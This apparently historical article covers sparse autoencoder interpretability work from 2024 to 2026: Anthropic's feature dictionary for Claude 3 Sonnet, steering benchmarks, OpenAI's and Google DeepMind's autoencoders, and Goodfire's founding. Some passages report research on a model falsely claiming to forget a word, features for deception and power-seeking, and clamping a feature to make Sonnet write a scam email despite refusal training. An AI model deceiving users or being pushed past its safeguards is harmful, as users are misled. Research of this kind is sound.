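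A feature for errors in computer code is more convincing, because the researchers tested simpler explanations for it. It was active when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It ignored "rihgt" in an English sentence and responded to other faults in code, such as division by zero, so it was not just detecting misspellings. When the researchers turned the feature up on a correct program, Sonnet produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they turned it far down on the faulty program, Sonnet gave the answer that the program would have produced without the mistake.

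Features could also show some of the steps behind an answer. The researchers asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it correctly answered "Sacramento". They switched off the active features one at a time. The five with the largest effect on the answer represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team. The researchers would have missed most of these if they had looked only at the most active features, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and some other sentences revealed nothing interesting.

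### Features for deception and other dangers

The team also searched for features related to harm and found some for security holes in software, racist and sexist claims, flattery, secrecy, power-seeking and making biological weapons. Several changed Sonnet's behaviour when the researchers turned them up. With the flattery feature at five times its normal maximum, Sonnet told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius. With a feature for scam emails at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email despite being trained to refuse.

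One experiment resembled a check that a safety inspector might want to run. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a model like Sonnet can't delete something from a conversation. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful reply. The researchers would not have thought to look for inner conflict, and they considered such surprises an important advantage of dictionary learning. But they used one simple prompt, which they chose because it reliably produced a false answer.

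Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown that any feature was "actually useful for safety", only that many might be. They thought it unsurprising that Sonnet represented betrayal and dangerous robots, since it had learned from many stories about them. When they asked Sonnet about itself, features for ghosts, entrapment and AI that threatens humanity became active, but they warned that Sonnet might use such features for harmless purposes, such as explaining that it has no feelings. They wanted to learn when the features become active, for instance whether they do so when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training.

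### How clamping changes a model

The researchers steered Sonnet by clamping a feature, which means holding it at a chosen strength whatever the text contains. They split the model's activations into the part the autoencoder could rebuild and the part it missed. They changed one feature's strength in the rebuilt part, then added the missed part back unchanged so that losing it would not also affect the output. The rest of the network ran as usual.

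The procedure comes down to one line:

x_new = x + (k − f)d

Here d is the feature's direction, with length 1, f is its strength on the current token, and k is the strength the researchers want. For example, an invented model might have only two activations, x = (6, 3), and a bridge feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8). The strongest value recorded for this feature is 1, and the researchers clamp it at 10. If the text doesn't mention the bridge, f is 0, so they add 10 × (0.6, 0.8) and get (12, 11). If the text mentions the bridge and f is already 1, they add only 9 times the direction. They repeat this at every token, including those in the user's question.

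Anthropic's researchers clamped Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value. Asked about its physical form, Sonnet normally answered that it was an AI model and had none. With the feature clamped, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The researchers usually had to set features to strengths that never occur naturally to get interesting effects. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, while in ordinary text several related features are active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense and might repeat the same word fragment endlessly.

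A company can also change a chatbot's behavior with a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions that the model reads before the user's question, but this relies on the model to follow them. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights through further training on chosen examples, but the developer still can't tell what the altered weights mean. Clamping leaves the weights and the input text unchanged, and the operator can adjust it with a single number or undo it at once. But it requires a trained autoencoder and access to the model's activations, and Anthropic's customers had neither.

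### Golden Gate Claude, 23 May 2024

Visitors to Anthropic's website could click a small picture of the bridge to talk to the clamped model. When someone asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge in the fog. Anthropic described the demonstration as a way to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have" and took it offline after 24 hours.

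Software developers enjoyed Golden Gate Claude. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer with a widely read blog, wrote of "big advances" on the day the paper appeared, and three days later called the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the model gave him one that began with a box of bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater. It also proposed Golden Gate as a name for a pet pelican.

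The press concentrated on the paper. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), published on 24 May, quotes Anthropic's description of its work as the first detailed look inside a modern commercial model, and suggests that such models might one day be easier to understand and control. Researchers outside the field also noticed the paper. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), a summary from a neuroscience group at the University of California, San Francisco, calls clamping one of the most striking parts of a "massive paper".

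This is good evidence that the work reached people beyond interpretability research within a week, but not that any of them wanted to buy it. The demonstration did give non-specialists a simple idea of what interpretability might be for, one that investors could understand as easily as programmers: finding a feature inside a model and adjusting it to change the model's behavior.

### Steering against simpler methods

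Steering has commercial value only if it works better than cheaper ways of controlling a model. Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison between feature steering and one alternative, using seven concepts. For each concept, they built a rival steering direction from only one or two examples by subtracting the activations for text without the concept from those for text with it. The rival worked about as well as the feature for two concepts, and only the feature worked for the other five. They noted that the rival might match or beat the feature with more examples, which most developers could supply.

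In a tougher test of the same model, published on 25 October 2024 as *Evaluating feature steering*, Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, at factors between −20 and 20. Sonnet kept most of its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. If these factors use the same units as those in the May paper, the bridge feature's setting of 10 was well outside that range, which would help explain the pretzel recipe.

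Even inside the range, features had effects that their labels didn't predict. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased a measure of gender bias by 10 per cent and a measure of age bias by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by about 4. The researchers had chosen and named these features by the text that activates them, and noted that this need not match the features' effects on the model's output.

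In one encouraging result, turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced the age-bias score by 17 per cent without lowering accuracy on the bias test. But in a limited comparison, ordinary written instructions were about as precise as steering. Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) described similar problems in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Turning up features for refusal made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on general tests.

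In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods on the same tasks. A model must follow an instruction, such as writing a poem, while working in a given concept, such as baseball. A second model awards 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluent English, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. A fluent recipe that mentions bridges but can't be cooked might therefore score 0. Averaged over tests on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, telling the model to include the concept scored about 0.9, while steering with sparse autoencoders scored under 0.2.

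Defenders of the method replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that features that put a concept into the output steered far better than features that only responded to it in the input. The latter steered poorly even when they looked relevant, which fits what Anthropic had found in October.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the labels. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag each post by topic. They matched each tag with the features most consistently active in posts with that tag, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each one, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features. With these changes, steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively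 little compute, on several of the websites' topics, but it still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting a little unfair, since developers train models to follow prompts, but they also describe steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

Their result shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well. It is harder for a company to find a good feature for the particular behaviour it wants to change, because the 50 best matches may not include one. Choosing the right feature was still an open problem in August 2026, when *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (2026)* found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best strategy.

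Autoencoders also had simpler competitors for detecting concepts, the other use Anthropic had hoped for. A linear probe is a single direction that researchers learn from labelled examples of one concept. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples, and found that probes did better than autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, reports that adding autoencoders to simple methods gave no consistent improvement, even in difficult cases. However, probes require someone to know in advance what to look for, so autoencoders still have an advantage in finding concepts nobody expected.

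Steering remained useful in research. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to a later Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complicated methods. That result supports using steering in safety research, but it is not a reason to pay for a dictionary of 34 million features.

### Why Anthropic paid for it

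Anthropic's own result on the one-layer model prompted it to make scaling up a priority. Templeton and colleagues wrote that a major worry at the time was that the method might fail on advanced models and so contribute nothing practical to AI safety. Anthropic wrote that it had made "a significant investment" in interpretability since its founding because it believed that understanding models would help make them safer. When it was founded, its investors included several large donors to AI safety.

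These are stated reasons, and Anthropic had an interest in appearing careful, but the reasons match how the researchers spent their time. Much of "Scaling Monosemanticity" is about deception, bias and dangerous content, and it explains at length why the findings might not help. It compares feature steering with a rival method only briefly, whereas a team developing a control product would have put that comparison first. The researchers wrote that they were testing whether features had the expected effects, not trying to improve steering for its own sake.

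Anthropic's commercial business supplied much of what the project needed. The company wrote that its skills from training Claude carried over to training very large autoencoders. The 26 authors also relied on the teams that had trained Sonnet and ran the computing clusters. An outside group with a grant would have needed Anthropic's permission to do this work, because it would otherwise have had no access to Sonnet's activations.

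There is also evidence of commercial purposes, mostly in how Anthropic presented the results. Its announcement praises Claude's "best-in-industry safety profile", a selling point for businesses that worry about what a chatbot might tell their customers. It also invites managers, scientists and engineers to apply for jobs on the team. A commenter on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, remembered clicking on a feature in Anthropic's online catalogue soon after the release and getting a job advertisement. Anthropic also prepared a short summary for policymakers. Its *Interpretability info sheet* suggests that people might one day change a model's behaviour very precisely by adjusting its features.

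The demonstration has the clearest link to the product side. Anthropic filed it under "Product" on its website. In a live blog of Anthropic's 2025 developer conference, Willison noted that "Mike" had pushed for its launch. This was presumably Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, who became Anthropic's head of product in May 2024. His support may explain why Anthropic released the demonstration to the public, but it can't explain why the company trained the autoencoders, because the research had become a priority about seven months before he arrived. The demonstration also cost little compared with the research it advertised.

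Anthropic's later work is stronger evidence that it wasn't funding interpretability mainly to control Claude better. By October 2024, its own tests had shown that steering was unreliable and that written instructions might work as well. That would have been a good time to cut back if better control had been the main goal, but in March 2025 Anthropic published a new method for following a model's computations. It gave two reasons for that work: to understand what its models can do, and to check that they do what the company intends. On its web page, Anthropic's interpretability team describes interpretability as a foundation for AI safety and says it increasingly applies its methods to real models.

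Anthropic named no customer who had asked for this research and no product that depended on it, and the research began before there was a demonstration that could attract customers or lead to products. Still, Anthropic sells safety as a feature of its product, so its safety and profit motives are hard to separate completely. It may have expected trustworthy models to earn more in the long run, and a reputation for serious research helps it hire.

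## OpenAI and Google DeepMind, June and July 2024: GPT-4 autoencoders and Gemma Scope

OpenAI announced a dictionary of features for GPT-4 on 6 June 2024, 16 days after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. On 31 July Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. Both companies had begun this work before Anthropic's paper came out, so the paper can at most have affected how fast they finished or how they presented the results.

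### The team that OpenAI disbanded

The GPT-4 work came from the interpretability group of OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to find out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* warns that such systems might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. The team planned to build an AI that could do safety research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of computing to scale up its work. Interpretability was part of the plan from the start because people would first need to know whether they could trust this AI. One proposed check was an automated search of its internals for signs of trouble.

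OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. On 21 May 2024, the same day Anthropic's paper came out, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that amount, citing half a dozen people familiar with it. Managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra processors. One source said that nobody had told the team how to interpret the promise, which could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

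Five of Kahn's sources said access to processors got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

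The paper appeared about three weeks after its team was disbanded. Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, noted that two of the paper's nine authors had just left OpenAI. Gao and colleagues thank Sutskever and Leike for making the work possible, and a manager, David Farhi, for supporting it after they left.

The project did get a lot of computing power. Its largest autoencoder was so big that the researchers split it into 512 pieces to train it, but they wrote that "compute constraints" kept them from training it until it stopped improving. The remark is consistent with Leike's complaint, but most researchers could use more computing power, so it doesn't prove that managers refused a request for this project.

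### How a TopK autoencoder works

The L1 penalty in Anthropic's autoencoders makes features look weaker than they are. Researchers also can't use it to set the number of active features directly. They have to pick a value for α, train the autoencoder and count how many features are active.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their encoder gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

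c = TopK(Mx + b)

L = ‖x − x′‖²

If k is 2 and the scores are 5, 4, 3 and −1, the strengths become 5, 4, 0 and 0. Training now reduces only the reconstruction error, so understating an active feature's strength no longer helps. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had published this kind of autoencoder in 2013. In OpenAI's tests it rebuilt activations more accurately than the plain kind with the same number of active features, and the advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. But it assigns exactly k features to every token, whether a comma or a technical term, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not the best arrangement.

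They also reduced the number of dead features, which had been a problem for Anthropic. In their own experiments, up to 90 per cent of features died without precautions. Two changes did most to prevent this. They started each feature with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. They also added a second training task, in which the autoencoder had to rebuild whatever its reconstruction had missed, x − x′, using only features that were currently dead. A dead feature could then become active again by representing something that the live ones had left out. The second task increased the amount of computation by about 10 per cent.

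Only 7 per cent of the features in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary were dead, by the test Anthropic had used. That left about 15 million live features out of 16 million, compared with about 12 million out of 34 million in Anthropic's dictionary. These counts are weak evidence of which company understood its model better, because the models were different and nobody knew how many features either one had.

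### What the GPT-4 dictionary contained

OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), describes a feature for things being flawed, especially people. The feature responded to a parent writing about toddlers and to a programmer writing that every system has "warts". Gao and colleagues also found features that responded to one concept in several languages, and others for difficult technical ideas such as rings in algebra. But many features had no clear pattern, and OpenAI admitted that it had no good way to check whether a label was right.

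The researchers showed how a label that is too broad can get a good score. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" did well on the automatic test that OpenAI had published in 2023, because it covered every case in which the feature was active. It also covered many cases in which the feature was inactive, but the test gave too little weight to those mistakes. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because their features become more specific and a broad label is wrong more often. Cunningham and colleagues had used the same test on their features in 2023.

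Gao and colleagues also showed that an autoencoder can look much better on one measure than on another. They replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on a measure that earlier papers had used. That measure compares the damage with the effect of setting all the activations to zero, which ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The researchers preferred to estimate how much computing it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as the altered GPT-4, and found that it would take only 10 per cent of what GPT-4 had taken.

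A larger dictionary would help, but the computing needed to train it rises quickly with size. To train a dictionary with n features until it stopped improving, the researchers needed an amount of text proportional to about n^0.65. The computing per token also grows roughly in proportion to n, so the total grows as about n^1.65. OpenAI estimated that a full map of a leading model might need billions or even trillions of features. Going from 16 million features to 1.6 billion would take about 2,000 times as much computing at this rate. Gao and colleagues expected the text requirement to rise faster at some point, because otherwise each feature would end up with almost no examples to learn from. Total computing would then also rise faster than n^1.65.

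OpenAI released its code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. For GPT-4, it offered only a website for viewing the features, so outsiders couldn't steer GPT-4 or repeat the main experiment.

### Whether Anthropic prompted OpenAI's paper

Sixteen days was too short to develop the method, run the scaling experiments, train the autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of text and write the paper. Gao and colleagues also list OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, which several of them had worked on, among earlier efforts to train autoencoders on small open models. Jeffrey Wu, one of the paper's main authors, had been following Anthropic's work on superposition since 2022.

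The researchers either changed the paper after Anthropic published or saw Anthropic's work in advance. The reference list includes web pages they consulted on 21 and 24 May. The paper cites *Scaling Monosemanticity* several times, takes its definition of a dead feature from it, and uses its method of searching for features in a small experiment on GPT-2. There they found a feature for profanity, and turning it down made GPT-2 swear less. They could have added this in a few days.

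Anthropic influenced the project much more through its earlier publications. OpenAI compared its autoencoders with the one Bricken and colleagues had described in October 2023, and its paper draws on training advice and scaling laws that Anthropic posted in April 2024. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic also commented on a draft of the paper. Gao and colleagues thank Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs Smith and Lee Sharkey for discussions. Some ideas from Cunningham and Smith's 2023 work, which had charitable support, probably reached OpenAI, but OpenAI paid for its own project.

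The OpenAI team's safety agenda explains the project better than rivalry does, because it came first and called for this kind of research. Rivalry may still have hurried the announcement, but there is no direct evidence that the company brought the date forward. The announcement describes OpenAI's methods as scaling "better than existing work", but researchers generally say such things about new methods. OpenAI said it hoped to use the features to monitor and steer its models, and planned to test this on its most advanced ones, but it named no product or customer. Its leaders had given the team much less computing than they had promised, which suggests they did not yet see the work as commercially urgent. By 2026 they were interested enough to consider buying Goodfire.

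### Gemma Scope's 400 dictionaries

Anthropic and OpenAI had each examined a single layer of a model with private weights. Google DeepMind used models with public weights and examined every layer of two of them.

Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope's autoencoders at three places in each layer. Attention, the first part of a layer, brings in information from earlier words. The second part, the MLP, then processes each word separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that Anthropic had studied. With autoencoders at all three places, a researcher can try to follow a concept through the model and find out which part produced it.

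The table shows the coverage reported in Google DeepMind's technical paper. The last column is a count based on those figures and excludes variants that differ only in how many features are active at once.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers covered | Usual dictionary sizes | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | All, at three places | 16,000 and 66,000 | 163 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | All, at three places | 16,000 and 131,000 | 259 |
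| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 3, residual stream only | 131,000 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 42 | 3, residual stream only | 16,000 and 131,000 | 6 |

Google DeepMind also trained larger dictionaries, with up to about a million features, at a few layers of the 2B and 9B models. Its autoencoders covered very little of the 27B, the largest model in the family. It released over 2,000 autoencoders, counting every variant. The main set contains more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. That total is close to the size of Anthropic's largest dictionary, but Google DeepMind's features are spread across hundreds of places in smaller models.

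The researchers trained each autoencoder on between 4 billion and 16 billion tokens, and saved the activations to disk to reuse them for many autoencoders. The activations from one place in one layer of the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes, and those for the whole project took up about 20 pebibytes, as much as a million copies of English Wikipedia. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days still cost at most about a tenth as much as computing them again once.

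These figures support Google DeepMind's stated reason for the project, that the high cost of training a complete set limited research outside industry. A student can afford to train earlier tools such as linear probes. A university group could also afford to train one small autoencoder, as Cunningham and colleagues had shown, but not hundreds of large ones, which took about 15 per cent as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind hoped that other researchers would use the set to study problems such as false statements by chatbots and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

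### How JumpReLU differs from the plain kind

Google DeepMind used its own type of autoencoder, named JumpReLU after the function in its encoder. An encoder has to detect which features are present and estimate how strong each one is. A plain ReLU autoencoder does both in a single step, and improving one can harm the other.

If scores below 1 are usually noise, a plain encoder can remove them by subtracting 1 from every score before applying ReLU, but this also subtracts 1 from the scores of features that are present. JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The table compares the three methods on invented scores for four features.

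| Scores | Plain ReLU, after subtracting 1 | TopK, with k = 2 | JumpReLU, with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0.5, 0.3, −1 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0.5, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 5, 3, 0.4, −1 | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 0, 0 |
| 5, 4, 3, −1 | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 0 |

TopK gives the correct strengths but always keeps two features, so it includes some noise in the first row and misses a real feature in the third. JumpReLU gets all three rows right because the number of active features can vary. In practice, the autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature during training.

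The training loss also changes. Instead of adding up the strengths, it counts the active features:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖c‖₀

Here ‖c‖₀ is the number of nonzero strengths, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. A feature with a strength of 5 gets the same penalty as one with a strength of 50, so the penalty does not push the autoencoder to understate either. Training works by making tiny adjustments, but a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged, so the researchers used scores close to the threshold to estimate the effect of moving it.

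JumpReLU improved only slightly on other recent designs. It reconstructed activations a little better than TopK, but human raters found little difference in how easy the two designs' features were to interpret. Benjamin Erichson and colleagues had proposed the JumpReLU function in 2019 for a different purpose, defending neural networks against inputs designed to fool them.

### Neuronpedia and its donors

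Most people who tried Gemma Scope without writing code did so on Neuronpedia, an independent website that hosts its public demonstration. Each feature has a page showing text where it is active and usually a suggested label. Visitors can also use the features to steer a model.

Johnny Lin, a software developer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, explains that he began with data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team and informal advice from William Saunders, who worked there. The site was originally a game in which players guessed what the neurons of GPT-2 small represented. Players sent in more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and turned the site into a tool for researchers, on the advice of Joseph Bloom, a researcher at MATS who had trained his own autoencoders.

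Charitable money for AI safety kept Neuronpedia running. Lin's page on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects, shows a first donation of $2,500 in 2023. The Long Term Future Fund, which had also supported Logan Smith, then gave Neuronpedia a grant. Lin lists that fund among the project's especially important contributors, along with the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn. Lin also paid some early bills himself and was open to selling investors a share of the project.

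Donors helped pay for the Gemma Scope pages too. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* is a request for the computing needed to make 40 million dashboards and to have a language model label the features. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, had finished about 20 per cent of the dashboards. Neel Nanda, who helped lead Gemma Scope at Google DeepMind, had suggested that it apply and expected to fund at least part of the request. According to the request, none of the organisation's other funding was for this task.

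Google paid to train the autoencoders, while charities paid for much of Neuronpedia, the website where the public could look through them. The donations weren't necessary for Gemma Scope, since Google could have afforded its own website, as OpenAI had built one for GPT-4, but they probably made it easier to use and available sooner. Other researchers gained more, because they could publish autoencoders on Neuronpedia without building a website each time. Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects* records a later grant from a donor who gave that reason, calling Decode Research valuable infrastructure for the field.

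### What prompted Gemma Scope

The argument from timing is weaker for Google DeepMind than for OpenAI, because Google DeepMind's announcement came ten weeks after Anthropic's paper. When training a 131,000-feature autoencoder on eight of Google's chips, its engineers could process 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, or 8 billion tokens in about a day. With enough chips, the company could have trained the whole set of autoencoders in those ten weeks.

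Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals in a progress update that predates its April 2024 paper on another autoencoder design. The team, which Tom McGrath had founded before he joined Goodfire, therefore already wanted to scale autoencoders before Anthropic did so in May. Anthropic had still influenced the team, which modelled the update on Anthropic's monthly reports and tried to replicate a remedy for dead features that Anthropic had suggested in January. The remedy worked less well than the older method until the team modified it.

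Google also had an interest in promoting its models. In its announcement, Google DeepMind said it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". If researchers choose Gemma for their experiments, Google gets free studies of its models, and more people learn to use them. Staff who worked on Gemma helped with the launch.

Promotion explains the free release better than it explains the research. The team had been working on autoencoders for months before it had anything to release, and its paper ends with a long list of unsolved problems, including whether the features are real. A safety team that wanted outside help would also have chosen an open model and given the tools away, so either motive would have led to the same decision. The announcement mentions no paying customers.

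### The March 2025 test against simple probes

In March 2025 the same team published the comparison in which linear probes beat autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues worried that they and others had invested heavily in a technique without knowing whether it worked. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a big advance, they should already help with some practical task.

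They chose a task on which they expected autoencoders to do well. A linear probe can use every number in a model's activations, so it might learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so and work better on new kinds of requests.

The researchers took harmful and harmless requests from public collections and made many of them harder to classify. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned others into harmless ones, for example by asking the chatbot only to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The training set had 4,046 examples. The test set had 3,850, which came from different collections and used two jailbreaks not in the training set. The detectors read the activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

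They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using the best single feature couldn't fit the training examples well. With about 20 features, it did nearly as well as the probe on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

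The researchers tested whether the training data was the problem, since Gemma Scope's contained no real chatbot conversations. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests than the probe trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some information that mattered for the task.

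The autoencoders also helped the researchers find flaws in the data, a benefit these scores don't show. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before the final tests, which probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study co-written by two of the same researchers, found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws.

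Smith and colleagues couldn't tell what caused the failure. "Harmful intent" may not be a single concept in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no feature for it, or the autoencoders may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The team changed its plans because of the number of similar disappointments, including weak results in steering and in removing knowledge from models, and wrote that this result alone would not have been enough. They decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the whole field had over-invested in them, but planned to keep using them to investigate puzzling behaviour in models.

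Charitable money contributed to this change of direction. Subhash and Josh mention in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they did the parallel study under Nanda at MATS, a training programme supported by philanthropy. The programme thus helped produce evidence against the method that earlier grants had helped develop. The team's willingness to publish its own bad results, which made Gemma Scope, among other products, look worse, also suggests that promoting Gemma was not its main purpose.

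### Gemma Scope 2

Nine months later, on 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released a much larger set of tools based on the same technique. The company had stopped trying to improve autoencoders but still used them. In the technical paper, dated 16 September, the company's researchers repeated that they were less excited about inventing new types of autoencoder. They wanted people to use the existing ones to trace how models reach their answers and to debug strange behaviour.

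Google DeepMind writes that it built the set "in response to a surge of recent work" that used autoencoders to study how models carry out tasks with several steps, and it singles out Anthropic's work on cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what the MLP part of a layer does to a list of activations, using a small number of features, where an autoencoder rebuilds the list itself. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. A cross-layer transcoder imitates the MLPs of all the layers together, so it can represent a concept that the model builds up over several layers as one feature instead of many.

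Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, while the first set covered only three layers of the largest model. Every dictionary also has a version for the chat model, further trained on real chatbot responses, which the first set lacked. Google DeepMind's demonstration, again on Neuronpedia, focuses on safety-related features in the largest model.

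Cross-layer transcoders were the most ambitious tools and the hardest to scale. Without special techniques, the computing they need grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind adapted software written by Leo Gao to make this growth roughly linear, but the number of parameters still grew with the square. It released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, it released single-layer transcoders and dictionaries that span four layers.

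## Goodfire's $7 million seed round, August 2024

The three labs had funded their interpretability work themselves and named no customers for it, but Goodfire's founders wanted to sell interpretability. On 15 August 2024, 86 days after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, they announced a $7 million seed round. The founders already wanted to start a business before the paper came out, but it appeared early enough to help them raise the money.

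### How the company began

Two of Goodfire's three founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, came from RippleMatch, an AI recruitment start-up. Ho had founded it in 2016, and Balsam was its first engineer. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety*, Balsam recalls that the release of ChatGPT shook him and that he soon decided there was "nothing else that was worth working on besides minimizing AI risk". Ho came to the same conclusion, and they resigned within a week of each other. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, says they left in 2023.

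Ho (2023) wrote on 14 December, in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, that he would start an organisation "in the new year" and hoped to hire around April. Nothing published in May 2024 can have prompted that decision. But he hadn't yet settled on interpretability. His post describes 11 possible businesses, including interpretability software, security software and a service that hires experts to label training data. He thought interpretability research was still at an early stage, and he had the impression that AI labs wanted to buy only adversarial testing, evaluations and data labelling.

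Tom McGrath, the third founder, had spent years on interpretability. He worked at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023, according to his biography in MATS's *Thomas McGrath*, and then joined South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people deciding what to work on next, probably in March 2024. (Contrary Research gives that as the date he left DeepMind.) While at South Park Commons, he decided that the best way to find out what interpretability was good for was to start a company. People in the field introduced him to Ho and Balsam, who had been discussing many of the ideas in a document he had written.

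It is unclear when the three met. Contrary Research dates Goodfire's founding to June 2024, which fits Goodfire's statement in April 2025 that it was less than a year old, though neither source makes clear whether this means legal incorporation. Anthropic's May paper could therefore have helped the founders choose interpretability over Ho's other ideas. It can't have done much more, because two of them had already left their jobs to work on AI risk and McGrath was already committed to the field. McGrath attributed everyone's excitement to sparse autoencoders in general, a breakthrough he dated to the previous year and a half.

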